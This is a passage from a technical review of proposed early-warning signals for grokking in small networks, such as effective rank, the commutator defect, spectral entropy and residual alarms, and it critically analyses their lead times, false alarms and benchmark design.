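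The revision also shows how much such a measure depends on knowing the structure of the task. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition when each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 5, for example, 3 = 2³ and 4 = 2², so 3 × 4 = 2⁵ = 2, because the powers of 2 repeat every four steps. A wave appears in the neurons' activity only if the answers are listed in the order of these powers. In 59 of 60 networks, the structure became visible earlier when Sivasankar used this order than when he used numerical or random order. The first version had averaged over a + b even for multiplication, which made synchronization seem to come 10,000 steps after grokking. A flat signal can therefore mean that the network has learned nothing yet, or that the experimenter is looking for the wrong pattern.

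Test accuracy is a strong competing predictor here too. In the first version's main run, it was already 10.6% at step 1,000, about ten times chance and 3,000 steps before the network grokked. The text reports an FSD of 0.84 at that step, but the same preprint also reports that FSD first crossed 0.80 at step 1,500.

### Representations that keep changing after grokking

Other measures describe how compact a representation is. A network that arranges its numbers in one circle needs only two dimensions to represent them, while random embeddings use many, so compression is a possible sign that grokking is near. *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, a July 2026 preprint by Truong, a member of the Hanoi team, tests whether such measures have settled by the time a network groks.

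The main measure is the effective rank of the embedding matrix. If q_i is the share of the matrix's squared singular values (the strengths of its independent directions) that belongs to direction i, then

effective rank = exp( −Σ q_i log q_i )

The effective rank is 2 when two directions are equally strong and 1.38 when their strengths are split 90–10. Truong trained two-layer MLPs on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, fixing the weight norm within each run and varying it across runs. Truong defined the grokking time as the step at which median test accuracy over six seeds reached 90%.

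In networks that went on to generalize fully, the effective rank was typically three to five times as high at grokking as at the end of training. The embeddings finished compressing about 17,000 to 18,000 steps after grokking, roughly as long as grokking itself had taken. At one fixed norm, the rank fell from 48 at grokking to 12 at the end of training. At a slightly lower norm, where test accuracy leveled off near 99%, it fell only from 46 to 42, so the rank at grokking barely distinguished the two networks.

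The problem extended beyond effective rank and fixed norms. In runs on addition with ordinary weight decay, Truong compared the values of three measures at grokking with their final values.

| Measure | Value at grokking relative to final value |
|---|---|
| Effective rank | 2.5–2.6 times |
| Participation ratio, 1/Σ q_i² | 2.2 times |
| Stable rank, 1/max q_i | 1.4–1.7 times |

The embeddings of a one-layer transformer showed a smaller discrepancy, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Even a measurement taken at the end of training can miss the final value. In some MLPs with weak weight decay, the rank stayed near 22 for a while after grokking and then collapsed to about 4.

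The timing also depends on the architecture. In a transformer without LayerNorm, 87% of the total fall in rank happened before the network grokked. Adding LayerNorm reduced this to 25%, and the figure for the MLP was 66%. These figures come from only a few seeds, but the difference is large. Truong had proposed in advance that LayerNorm delays compression by making the network insensitive to the scale of its embeddings. In a control that added only this property, the figure was 90%, so the cause remains unknown.

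The final rank of a grokked network is therefore a poor threshold for forecasting. The MLPs reach it long after their test accuracy has risen, so watching test accuracy works better. A higher rank threshold could still give a warning in time, because part of the compression comes before grokking. This may be why spectral entropy, a closely related measure, crossed its threshold before grokking in the Hanoi team's earlier preprint. The higher rank threshold has to be set using values recorded before grokking in similar runs, and the LayerNorm result suggests that it would not carry over to a different architecture.

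Truong disputes a claim by Yunis and colleagues (2024) that networks find low-rank solutions at the same moment as they grok, but does not say that any particular study mistook a temporary value for a final one. Truong's preprint does not test the RQI, the Fourier losses or ILDR, so its results are not direct evidence against them. It cites the first version of Sivasankar's preprint for an example of a measure that changes before grokking, but Sivasankar no longer relies on that result.

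## Measurements of loss curvature and weight spectra during the delay

Most measures of a network's internal structure require the test answers or some knowledge of the solution. Measuring the shape of the training loss or the pattern of recent weight changes requires neither. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) proposes a curvature signal, the commutator defect, and measures it on modular arithmetic. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) applies it to two other tasks. Both are single-author preprints.

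### The commutator defect

To compute the defect, the experimenter takes one gradient step on a small batch A of training examples and then one on another batch B. Starting again from the same weights θ, the experimenter takes the two steps in the opposite order. If g_A(θ) is the gradient on batch A, the first order ends at

θ_AB = θ − ηg_A(θ) − ηg_B(θ − ηg_A(θ))

and the defect measures how far this is from the end point of the other order:

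defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

The step size η is 0.001 here, whatever learning rate the run itself uses. On a flat or evenly sloping loss surface, the gradients don't change between steps, so both orders end at the same weights and the defect is zero. For small steps,

defect ≈ ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ · ‖g_B‖)

where H_A and H_B are the Hessians of the two batch losses. Xu treats the defect as a measure of curvature, but it also depends on the size of the gradients. Suppose a network has a single weight, the two batches have curvatures of 1 and 2, and both gradients are 0.1. The defect is then 10. If both gradients shrink to 0.01 while the curvatures stay the same, it rises to 100. Gradients usually shrink after a network memorizes its training data, so the defect could rise in a network that never generalizes, unless the curvature shrinks just as fast.

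Each pair of batches requires four gradient computations. Xu takes the median over nine pairs on modular arithmetic and five on the other tasks. Measuring five pairs every 100 steps adds about 20% to the computation needed for training, with batches of the usual size. The alarm, which Xu calls the defect onset, fires when the median exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, where the baseline is the median of the first three measurements.

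### Lead times on three tasks

In the arithmetic study, Xu trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table for each of six operations modulo 97. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, four operations grokked on all three seeds. In these 12 runs, the alarm came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%, with a mean lead of 1,117 steps.

The other two tasks involve sequences. In SCAN, the network translates commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. In the Dyck task, it reads 24 brackets and gives the nesting depth after each one, so the depths for "(()" are 1, 2 and 1. For both tasks, Xu sets T_grok at 98% test accuracy over three consecutive evaluations. Across runs with different learning rates, Xu fits the lead time to

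lead time = C · T_grok^α

| Task | Training examples | Runs in the fit | α | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 4,704 | 43 | 1.27 | 0.97 |
| SCAN | 2,048 | 11 | 1.18 | 0.990 |
| Dyck | 50 | 15 | 1.13 | 0.908 |

Xu gives the number of Dyck runs as 14, but the listed lead times reproduce the reported fit only when all 15 are included. R² is the share of variation the fit explains. Because α is above 1 on every task, Xu concludes that slower runs get proportionally more warning. At the slowest learning rates, the alarm came within the first 3–5% of the time to grokking.

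The fits leave out grokking runs without a detectable onset. This excluded only one run on SCAN but seems to have excluded many on modular arithmetic, where four operations grokked at all six learning rates. With three seeds each, those operations should give 72 runs, but the fit includes only 43.

### What the lead-time law can forecast

A high R² is partly built into these fits, because the lead time is T_grok minus the onset step. On SCAN, T_grok ranges from 1,700 to 115,000 steps, while the onset ranges only from 700 to 3,000. Almost all of the variation in lead time therefore comes from T_grok.

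An alarm that fired at step 1,000 of every run, regardless of the network's state, would do about as well. Its lead times on the same 11 SCAN runs would give α = 1.21 and R² = 0.985. The reported fit is therefore no evidence that the timing of the defect helps predict when grokking occurs.

An exponent above 1 also can't hold for arbitrarily slow runs, because it would eventually make the lead time longer than the run. On Dyck, removing one run with a lead of only 200 steps lowers the exponent to 0.97.

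To use the SCAN law as a forecast, an experimenter who sees the alarm at step t_onset has to solve

t_onset = T_grok − 0.149 · T_grok^1.18

If f is the lead time divided by T_grok, a small error in the onset changes the forecast by

ΔT_grok ≈ Δt_onset / (1 − αf)

The denominator is close to zero when the lead takes up about 85% of the run, so small errors in the onset cause very large errors in the forecast. The table shows the law applied to five of the runs.

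| T_grok | Actual onset | Onset according to the law | Change in forecast if onset is 100 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 800 | 730 | +300 |
| 4,000 | 1,500 | 1,350 | +460 |
| 7,000 | 1,700 | 1,870 | +740 |
| 27,000 | 2,000 | 1,750 | −970 |
| 115,000 | 3,000 | −24,600 | no valid forecast |

According to the law, the latest possible onset is about step 2,390, in a run that groks near step 15,600. An alarm at step 2,000 is consistent with two grokking times, about steps 8,100 and 24,400. The alarm in the slowest run came at step 3,000, which is too late to match any grokking time under the law.

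Among runs with the same learning rate, the timing of the alarm is also a poor predictor of when grokking occurs. On SCAN with η = 0.0005, the alarm came at step 1,500 on two seeds, which grokked at steps 4,000 and 16,000. On Dyck with η = 0.001, it came at step 200 on all three seeds, which grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. On Dyck with η = 0.0001, the run with the earliest alarm grokked last.

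### Lead times and the accuracy threshold

Much of the reported lead time on SCAN and Dyck comes when the network already generalizes well. In a separate analysis of three seeds per task, Xu records when test accuracy first reaches 95%.

| Task and seed | Defect onset | 95% test accuracy | Sustained 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 |
| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 |
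| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 6,500 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 7,200 |

With the 95% threshold, the mean lead falls from 4,733 to 800 steps on Dyck and from 5,767 to 2,033 on SCAN, though the alarm still comes first in all six runs.

The requirement that test accuracy stay above the threshold for three consecutive evaluations matters most at high learning rates. In one Dyck run with η = 0.01, test accuracy first exceeded 98% at step 900 but kept dropping back, and it didn't meet the requirement until step 11,900. The alarm also fired at step 900, so Xu counts a lead of 11,000 steps even though test accuracy had already reached the target by then.

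### False alarms

In the arithmetic study, networks trained on a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab never grokked, although their defect grew to 30–50 times its baseline, well above the tenfold threshold in the alarm rule. The defect also grew in networks trained on the other four operations without weight decay, which did not generalize either.

For the operations that grokked, the defect eventually rose to at least 513 times its baseline, compared with at most 47 times for the two that didn't. Xu points out that the curves overlap early in training, so this separation is visible only in hindsight. Xu concludes that the defect can indicate that the loss surface is changing but can't predict whether a network will grok.

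The SCAN and Dyck study reports no false positives among six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of them grokked. Xu doesn't report how often the alarm fired in those runs, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

### Amplifying and suppressing the defect

Xu also tested whether the defect has a causal role. In the arithmetic study, Xu identified 16 main directions along which the attention weights had moved during training, then weakened the part of each gradient outside those directions. Weakening it by 75% delayed grokking by 600–800 steps, and removing all of it prevented grokking in each of the 12 runs.

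Completely removing the part of the gradient outside the chosen directions does not give good evidence about curvature, because confining a network with 290,000 weights to 16 random directions also prevented grokking. When that part was only weakened, using random directions changed the grokking time by fewer than 50 steps. But almost all of a gradient lies outside 16 random directions, so this control shrinks nearly the whole gradient by the same factor, and AdamW largely cancels such a change when it rescales the gradient.

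To amplify the defect, Xu pushed the weights along the direction θ_AB − θ_BA by 50 to 500 times the size of a gradient step. All 27 runs, including controls with random pushes, grokked at about the usual time.

The other two tasks gave different results. On Dyck, a single push brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to 1,500, and suppression delayed it to about 4,500. On SCAN, a single push stopped the network from grokking within the allotted steps. With repeated noise, it grokked near step 8,500, about 11% sooner than the fastest baseline seed, which grokked near step 9,500. Xu describes this as a 32% speed-up, which doesn't match the step counts. The ordinary SCAN runs at the same learning rate grokked earlier than both, between steps 6,500 and 7,200.

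Xu concludes that movement outside the main directions is necessary for grokking on all three tasks. However, one form of suppression delayed grokking on SCAN without preventing it, and both forms did the same on Dyck. The treatments also change the gradients, so they can't isolate the effect of the defect.

### Directions of weight change

Principal component analysis finds the directions that account for most of the movement of the weights during training. On a Dyck run with η = 0.001, the share of movement along the first direction peaked at step 600, which was 2,300 steps before test accuracy reached a sustained 98%. On SCAN, the share was still rising when the network grokked, so a forecaster waiting for a peak would have missed the grokking. Even on Dyck, the peak is doubtful as an early warning, because test accuracy in that run had already reached 95% by step 600.

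*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) analyzes only the last 20 changes in the attention weights, δ_1 to δ_20, instead of the whole path. It computes the matrix of their dot products, G_ij = δ_i · δ_j, whose eigenvalues σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … measure how much of the recent movement lies along each independent direction. A few leading directions stand out from the rest. Xu calls these the spectral edge and tracks the gap σ_2 − σ_3.

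| Runs | Runs in which the gap declined | Mean decline |
|---|---|---|
| Four operations that grok, λ = 1 | 12 of 12 | 40-fold |
| The same operations, λ = 0 | 0 of 12 | 1.2-fold |
| Two operations that don't grok, λ = 1 | 1 of 6 | 1.5-fold |
| The same two operations, λ = 0 | 0 of 6 | 1.1-fold |

This separates grokking from non-grokking runs almost perfectly, but it can't forecast grokking because the decline is the gap early in training divided by the gap after grokking. In the arithmetic study, Xu measured the gap at the grokking step instead and still found declines of 15- to 111-fold. Some of the decline therefore happens before grokking and gives about 1,000 steps of warning, according to Xu, but neither study tests a fixed threshold on new runs.

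The comparison is also easier than it looks because 18 of the 24 control runs had no weight decay, a setting the experimenter knows before training. The six controls with weight decay are a harder test, and the gap declined in one of them. The two preprints differ on that run, which is listed in the arithmetic study among the runs without weight decay.

The gap also depends on the size of the weight changes. If every change were half as large, all the eigenvalues and the gap would be a quarter as large. A 40-fold decline in the gap could therefore occur if the weight changes became about six times smaller, even if their directions stayed the same.

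### Spectral entropy

In their spectral-entropy preprint, Truong and colleagues record the activations just before the output layer on 512 training examples. If p_k is the share of their variance along direction k, and d is the number of dimensions, then

spectral entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k / log d

The entropy is 1 when the activity spreads evenly over all directions and 0 when it lies along one. The main experiment used a one-layer transformer with 128 dimensions, trained on 20% of the addition table modulo 97 with ten seeds. On average, the entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to 0.609 at grokking, which is equivalent to going from 44 equally active dimensions to 19. The mean grokking time was 14,360 steps.

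The entropy at grokking averaged 0.609 and ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 across runs. Truong and colleagues say that it fell below 0.609 before grokking in every run, but since the entropy declines steadily, a network that grokked at 0.654 had not yet crossed 0.609. The reported mean lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which raises an alarm when the entropy falls by more than 0.05 over five measurements (1,000 steps). The alarm came before grokking on all ten seeds for addition but on only five of ten for multiplication in S5.

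Their forecast uses the distance between the current entropy H and the threshold:

remaining steps ≈ 245,000 · (H − 0.609)^1.65

An entropy of 0.70, for example, gives a forecast of about 4,700 more steps. The formula explains 54% of the variation in the remaining time. Its reported average error of about 4% applies to forecasts made one step before grokking. When Truong and colleagues left out each seed in turn, the average error at that point was 3.2% of the grokking time, or roughly 460 steps.

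The reported mean warning of 12,370 steps is no more useful in practice, because it starts when the forecast first comes within 20% of the true grokking time, and an experimenter can't identify that point until the network has grokked. Truong and colleagues compare entropy with six other predictors, including the weight norm, but not with a simple countdown from the average grokking time.

Truong and colleagues also tried to slow the fall in entropy by mixing 10% of another example's activations into each example's. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps (p = 0.044). When they also rescaled the weights to match the usual norm, the delay grew to about 8,300 steps, and 28 of 30 seeds grokked. The norm therefore doesn't explain the delay, but entropy may not either. Mixing unrelated examples shrinks the variance in every direction by about the same factor, which leaves the entropy unchanged.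 It also makes the training task harder, which could delay grokking by itself. They acknowledge that they haven't ruled out such side effects.

The one control network that didn't grok, an MLP trained on addition modulo 41, produced a false alarm. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. Truong and colleagues suggest that MLPs lack the transformer's tendency to learn Fourier features. That can't be the whole explanation, because MLPs grok modular addition in several other studies and in the team's own clamp experiments.

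### Similarity between attention heads

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes two signals that take much less computation to measure. A transformer has several attention heads, each of which assigns a weight to every input symbol, and these weights form the head's attention pattern. The first signal is the average cosine similarity between the patterns of different heads. The second is the standard deviation, across heads, of attention entropy, which measures how evenly a head spreads its attention. The network already computes the attention patterns to produce its answers, so measuring both signals every ten steps adds only about 3% to the training time.

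In the main experiment, a four-layer transformer with eight heads per layer learned addition modulo 97. The average similarity between heads rose from 0.93 to 0.995 around the time of grokking. It then fell to 0.88 while test accuracy stayed high, so the largest differences between heads appeared too late to predict grokking.

Verma also measured how the outcome depends on weight decay. Over 210 runs, half of the networks were expected to grok at λ = 0.0158, with a 95% interval from 0.0109 to 0.0200. Above that value, the grokking time followed

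T_grok ∝ (λ − 0.0158)^(−0.757)

The two signals have to improve on this kind of forecast. Verma trained classifiers on measurements from epoch 1,000 of 998 runs to predict whether a network would grok and keep its test accuracy. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The test set contained 50 runs with new seeds and two new weight decays, 0.025 and 0.04. The law predicts grokking in those runs at roughly 5,800 and 2,800 epochs, respectively, so the measurements usually came before the transition.

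The better classifier scored an AUC of 0.799, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Verma had set a passing score of 0.85 before looking at the results, and therefore calls the signals "correlational only". Verma's test was stricter than those applied by Xu or by Truong and colleagues, because it included failed runs, new settings and a passing score chosen in advance.

The classifier that scored 0.799 used weight decay, the weight norm and test accuracy as well as the attention signals. It relied most on weight decay, followed by the weight norm. Verma doesn't report its accuracy without the attention signals, so how much they add is unknown.

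Two control experiments also weaken the case for using differences between heads as an early sign of grokking. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorize, developed differences of the same order of magnitude as those in some networks that learned addition. When Verma reset two of the eight heads at the point of greatest difference, later differences were smaller, but all 20 networks still grokked, and the timing did not change significantly.

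## Alarms scored against runs that never grok

An alarm that fires before grokking in every run that groks is useful only if it rarely fires in runs that never grok. Two preprints from 2026 use a fixed alarm rule and count both missed grokking and false alarms. Wang and colleagues test one signal on a few runs of modular addition, and Howe scores many signals on 466 runs in a forecasting benchmark.

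### An alarm that fires when a simple fit fails

Wang and colleagues look for periods when the network's answers on its training data stop changing in a simple, predictable way. The method has four steps:

1. Every two training steps, record the log-probability that the network gives to the correct answer on each of 100 training examples.
2. Summarize the 100 values by 19 quantiles, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. These show how the values are spread, which an average would hide.
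3. Divide training into windows of 500 steps. In each window, fit a linear rule that predicts the next readings from the most recent ones, and keep its ten leading patterns.
4. Starting from the first readings in the window, apply the rule repeatedly to reconstruct the rest.

The technique comes from fluid mechanics, where it is called dynamic mode decomposition. If ξ_t stands for the readings at time t, stacked with a few later ones, and ξ̂_t for their reconstruction, then

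residual = √( Σ ‖ξ_t − ξ̂_t‖² / Σ ‖ξ_t‖² )

Suppose each reading is a single log-probability and the rule multiplies it by a fixed number. The series −4, −2, −1, −0.5 halves each time, so the rule reproduces it exactly and the residual is 0. For −4, −2, −1, −3, the best multiplier is 0.62, which gives −4, −2.5, −1.5, −0.9. The last value is far from −3, and the residual is 0.40.

The alarm fires when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows. Wang and colleagues chose both numbers by rule of thumb and did not tune them on the test runs. Two windows take 1,000 steps to observe, which is a long time for networks that grok near step 3,400. To use the rule during training, an experimenter also has to compute the baseline from windows that have already ended.

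### Four timely alarms and six false ones

The main test used five runs that grokked and 12 that did not, all with new seeds. The table compares the chosen rule (middle row) with a looser and a stricter one.

| Residual needed for an alarm | Grokking runs caught in time | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right, leaving out late ones | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 31% | 1,774 |
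| 10 times baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 40% | 1,068 |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 40% | – |

The chosen rule caught 80% of the grokking runs and gave false alarms on half of the runs that never grokked. Four of its 11 alarms (36%) were right. The table gives 40% because it leaves out the alarm on the fifth grokking run, which came too late. Picking runs at random would have been right 29% of the time, so an alarm was only modest evidence that a run would grok. With so few runs, the catch rate and false-alarm rate are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 28% to 99.5% and 21% to 79%, respectively.

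The median lead of 1,068 steps has a 95% interval of 142 to 2,426. Together with the other reported figures, this implies that the four leads were 142, 574, 1,562 and 2,426 steps, and that the alarm on the fifth run came 226 steps after it grokked. Including the late alarm lowers the median to 574 steps. Because the timing varies so much, an experimenter who saw the alarm would know little about how long to wait.

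Wang and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.93 (95% interval 0.75 to 1). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen non-grokking run. The five grokking runs and 12 non-grokking runs make 60 pairs, and the grokking run scored higher in 56 of them.

This ranking looks much better than the alarm itself, probably because it ignores timing. The strictest rule missed three grokking runs and fired on three runs that never grokked. If the three missed runs had all scored lower than the three false alarms, at least nine pairs would have been in the wrong order and the AUROC could not have exceeded 0.85. The actual AUROC was higher, so some of the misses were probably late alarms, which are useless as forecasts but still raise the AUROC.

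### How common grokking is

The share of alarms that are right also depends on how many runs grok. If a share π of runs grok, and the alarm fires in time on a share s of those and on a share f of the rest, then, leaving out late alarms,

share of alarms that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

A collection of runs can contain far fewer successes than Wang and colleagues' test set. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes 1,000 runs of one task, of which 177 ended with at least 95% test accuracy. Only 105 of those had a plateau of at least 5,000 steps followed by a steep rise. The table applies the chosen rule's rates, s = 0.8 and f = 0.5, to several collections.

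| Collection of runs | Share that grok | Share of alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Kataria's completed runs | 83% | 89% |
| Test runs of Wang and colleagues | 29% | 40% |
| The 1,000 runs, counting all 177 successes | 18% | 26% |
| The 1,000 runs, counting only the 105 clear cases | 10.5% | 16% |

The alarm would look excellent in Kataria's sweep, but always predicting grokking would be right 83% of the time there. In a collection where only 18% of runs grok, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 50% to about 17% for half of the alarms to be right. These figures assume that the alarm's error rates stay the same in a new collection, which its behavior on other seeds makes doubtful.

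### A second set of seeds and a comparison with the weight norm

Wang and colleagues applied the same rule to a second set of runs with reused seeds, five that grokked and 11 that did not, and the alarm never fired. If alarms were equally likely in both sets and the runs were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The sets therefore probably differ in some way that a threshold of ten times baseline does not account for. They acknowledge that this result does not support their choice of threshold.

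The weight norm ranked runs even better than the residual. On a pool of 22 runs, the highest norm reached during training had an AUROC of 0.98, and the largest change in the norm scored 0.99. The highest residual scored only 0.41, slightly worse than guessing, because runs without weight decay had some of the highest residuals but did not grok within the limit. The residual can therefore rank runs very well or very poorly, depending on how the experimenter summarizes its curve as one number.

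A signal's maximum over the whole run can occur after grokking, so it can't be used as a forecast. Wang and colleagues instead set each signal's alarm threshold to give 50% false alarms on the reused seeds. The residual alarm then caught three of four new grokking runs, with a short median lead of 274 steps. The norm alarm never fired, although the norm was better at separating runs that grok from runs that don't.

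Neither ranking shows that the signal adds information beyond the training settings. The runs that grokked within 6,000 steps had a weight decay of at least 1, and the test excluded those with a weight decay of 2. Weight decay alone would probably have separated most of the remaining runs.

Wang and colleagues added small random changes to the weights to test whether training behaves differently when the residual is high. Over the next 1,000 steps, test accuracy moved about three times as far from its normal course when the residual was high as when it was low. Sorting the same experiments by weight norm reversed the pattern. This is some evidence that the residual identifies the transition, but a small shift in timing will cause a large difference in accuracy while accuracy is rising steeply.

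The alarm also transferred only partly to other settings. It gave a shorter lead on modular multiplication and failed on addition with half the table as training data. In a smaller network, the residual peaked at 0.24 on average, compared with 0.63 in the standard one, so a rule tuned to one size may not suit another. Wang and colleagues also tried using the alarm to control training by halving the learning rate at each alarm, but one of ten runs failed to grok and the others did not reliably grok sooner.

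### Runs that stopped too early

A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing why some runs did not grok. Many may have been censored, meaning that training ended before they could grok. Wang and colleagues stopped training at step 6,000, when their eight standard networks without weight decay had an average test accuracy of 33%. That is far above chance, so some were already generalizing.

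Runs with weak weight decay raise the same problem. Networks with a weight decay of λ = 1 grokked near step 3,400. If grokking time is proportional to 1/λ, as weight-norm theories predict, networks with λ = 0.5 would grok near step 6,800 and networks with λ = 0.25 near step 13,600. If training stopped before these networks grokked, an alarm at step 5,000 would be wrongly counted as false.

Longer training could change the score in either direction. If all 12 of the other runs eventually grokked, the six false alarms would become correct and the six runs without an alarm would become misses. The rule would have caught 10 of 17 runs, or 59%, and no non-grokking runs would be left for calculating a false-alarm rate. Some alarms would come tens or hundreds of thousands of steps before grokking, which would make them even less useful for predicting when it happens.

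*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) handles censored runs more openly. It reports ">50K" for a run that has not reached the accuracy threshold by epoch 50,000, and gives the number of runs that did. It also calculates a restricted mean, which counts each censored run as 50,000. For Manir and Rupa's five seeds, three of which grokked by step 50,000, the restricted mean at that limit is 36,800 steps. Averaging only those three runs gives 28,000.

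The restricted mean uses every run, but it still depends on the limit and can't show whether an alarm was false. A forecaster could add a third outcome, "undecided", for alarms that can't be judged true or false. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* uses a similar label for runs that are too short to show whether a network's representation has finished compressing.

### Runs that an experimenter blocks

An experimenter can get clearer negative runs by changing the training so that the network is unlikely ever to generalize. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, did this with a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97. The training examples were sorted into groups, and an extra loss pulled together the network's internal representations of examples in the same group. Only some of the groupings matched the task. Howe (2026), in *What Makes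 a Representational Prior Work?*, added a grouping by the size of the two numbers.

| Extra constraint on training | Runs that generalized within 50,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 |
| Group examples with the same a + b | 22 of 30 |
| Group examples with the same a − b | 14 of 15 |
| Group examples whose numbers fall in the same ranges of ten | 1 of 15 |
| Group examples at random | 0 of 20 |
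| No grouping, but the weight norm copied from a run grouped by a + b | 0 of 15 |

The random grouping had the same group sizes and the same kind of loss as the grouping by a + b, so the extra loss alone does not explain the failures. According to Howe, they occur because a random grouping forces the network to memorize. Grouping by a − b is wrong for addition, but the network can satisfy it with the same periodic features it needs for the task.

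Even these runs might have grokked with more training. Ordinary runs in this setup took a median of 19,950 steps to grok, and the limit was only 2.5 times that. Several of the runs grouped by ranges of ten had substantial test accuracy when training stopped, and Howe concludes that the constraint delays grokking far beyond the limit without preventing it. Some of the runs grouped by a + b also stalled, and one was at 28% and still improving slowly at the end. An alarm on a stalled run could be correct but very early, while an alarm on a run that stays at chance level is more clearly false.

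Networks trained on random labels are cleaner negatives, because they have no rule to find. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained five MLPs on random labels. They also used seven transformers that memorized addition but did not generalize within 25,000 steps. Six of these had weaker weight decay than the main runs, which usually delays grokking, and the seventh was an ordinary run that had not finished. Ordinary transformers in the same study grokked as late as step 21,000, so the seven may only have needed more training.

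### Runs built to fool the alarm

A run blocked from grokking is an easy test for an alarm if none of the usual changes happen in it. A harder test is a trap, a run in which the experimenter produces the alarm's signal without the generalization it is meant to predict. Training on random labels can serve as a trap for signals that respond to memorization.

Mehendale and Chopra measured how periodic a network's hidden units are. This measure rose before grokking, as expected from the Fourier circuit, but it also rose in every network that never grokked, including all five trained on random labels. If they had tested it only on runs that grokked, it would have seemed a reliable early warning. They conclude that it can't serve as one without test labels.

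They also tried 63 combinations of signal, window length and threshold. Only the gradient norm gave an early alarm on every grokking seed and no false alarms. They call this result exploratory, and that caution is justified. A worthless rule that fires on half of all non-grokking runs has a 1 in 32 chance of raising no alarm on the five control runs, so about two of 63 such rules would pass by luck. Fewer would also give an early alarm on every grokking seed, but the gradient-norm rule still needs a test on new runs.

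Window length can matter as much as the choice of signal. Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, reports that a spectral detector gave false alarms on a control without weight decay with a short window but not with a longer one. Longer windows smooth out brief fluctuations but make the detector slower to respond.

The threshold must also be the same for both kinds of error. In a study of groupings, Howe reports that internal structure came before generalization, and predicted it, in all 95 runs. The test measures how similar the representations of examples with the same answer are, and how far the number embeddings concentrate on a few frequencies. Every run that generalized had first passed 0.05 on the similarity measure or 0.45 on the frequency measure, and no run passed 0.8 on the frequency measure without generalizing. An alarm set at the lower thresholds would therefore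 have missed no run that generalized, and one set at 0.8 would have raised no false alarms, but Howe doesn't report a single threshold that does both before grokking.

### Howe's benchmark on 466 runs

Howe's forecasting benchmark applies these stricter tests. It includes runs deliberately constructed not to grok, and Howe set the criteria for failure in advance. The benchmark is one author's unreviewed work, and the criteria were recorded in dated entries in Howe's public code repository, not registered with a third party.

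The forecasts did well at first, with Howe reporting a median lead of 10,400 steps on held-out seeds. That is about half the length of an ordinary run in the grouping experiments and roughly ten times the median lead that Wang and colleagues report, though their networks grok about six times sooner. But a new seed is an easy test, because everything else about the training stays the same.

Forecasters based on the weight norm failed when Howe changed the training, because networks could then generalize at a different norm. In the grouping experiments, ordinary networks settle at a norm of about 50, but networks grouped by a + b generalized at norms of 105 to 150. A forecaster that predicted grokking only near the usual norm would have missed them.

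Runs with copied weight norms are an even harder test. Howe recorded the weight norm at every step of 15 runs grouped by a + b, then imposed the same norms on ordinary training with the same seed. None of the copies generalized, not even the copy of a run that had grokked at step 9,800. That run and its copy had identical norms throughout, so a forecaster that uses only the norm has to give both the same forecast, which will be wrong for one of them.

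Howe's repair combines the norm with a content measure, which tracks whether the network has started to represent the structure of the task. The alarm fires only if the content measure is high enough and the norm is within a set range. A network with a copied norm would score too low on the content measure, because it never develops the structure. The norm range helps exclude networks that develop some structure but then stall at a high norm.

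No forecaster, including the combined rule, gave useful forecasts on the modular arithmetic runs while staying within Howe's maximum false-alarm rate of 5%, because some traps produced a stronger signal than the runs that grokked. If a tenth of the non-grokking runs score higher than every grokking run, for example, any threshold strict enough to keep false alarms to 5% will miss every grokking run.

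The signal ranks some runs in the wrong order, so a better threshold can't solve this problem. The experimenter needs either a different signal or a narrower claim about which runs the alarm covers. Removing the traps from the test would lower the measured false-alarm rate without improving the alarm, although it may be reasonable if nothing like them occurs in ordinary training.

### Thresholds that did not transfer

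Thresholds fitted in one domain also failed in another. This agrees with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose rule raised 11 alarms on one set of seeds and none on the other. A forecaster would have to refit the threshold for each new kind of training, which requires runs that have already grokked and runs that have not.

One candidate in the benchmark was a probe that needed no test labels, which would have made it much more practical. It passed the first round but failed a confirmation test. Howe found that the probe had detected the intervention used to change the training rather than upcoming generalization.

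The grouping experiments show how easily this could happen. In one, Howe pulled together the representations of a + b and b + a, which needs no labels, and all 15 networks grokked. With random groups, none of the 20 did. A probe that measured the similarity between a + b and b + a could separate these two sets of runs, but only because the experimenter had forced the similarity in one of them. The probe might be useless for ordinary runs, where nobody has imposed either grouping. Ruling this out requires each intervention to appear among both the grokking and the non-grokking runs.

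### Few false alarms or robustness to new recipes

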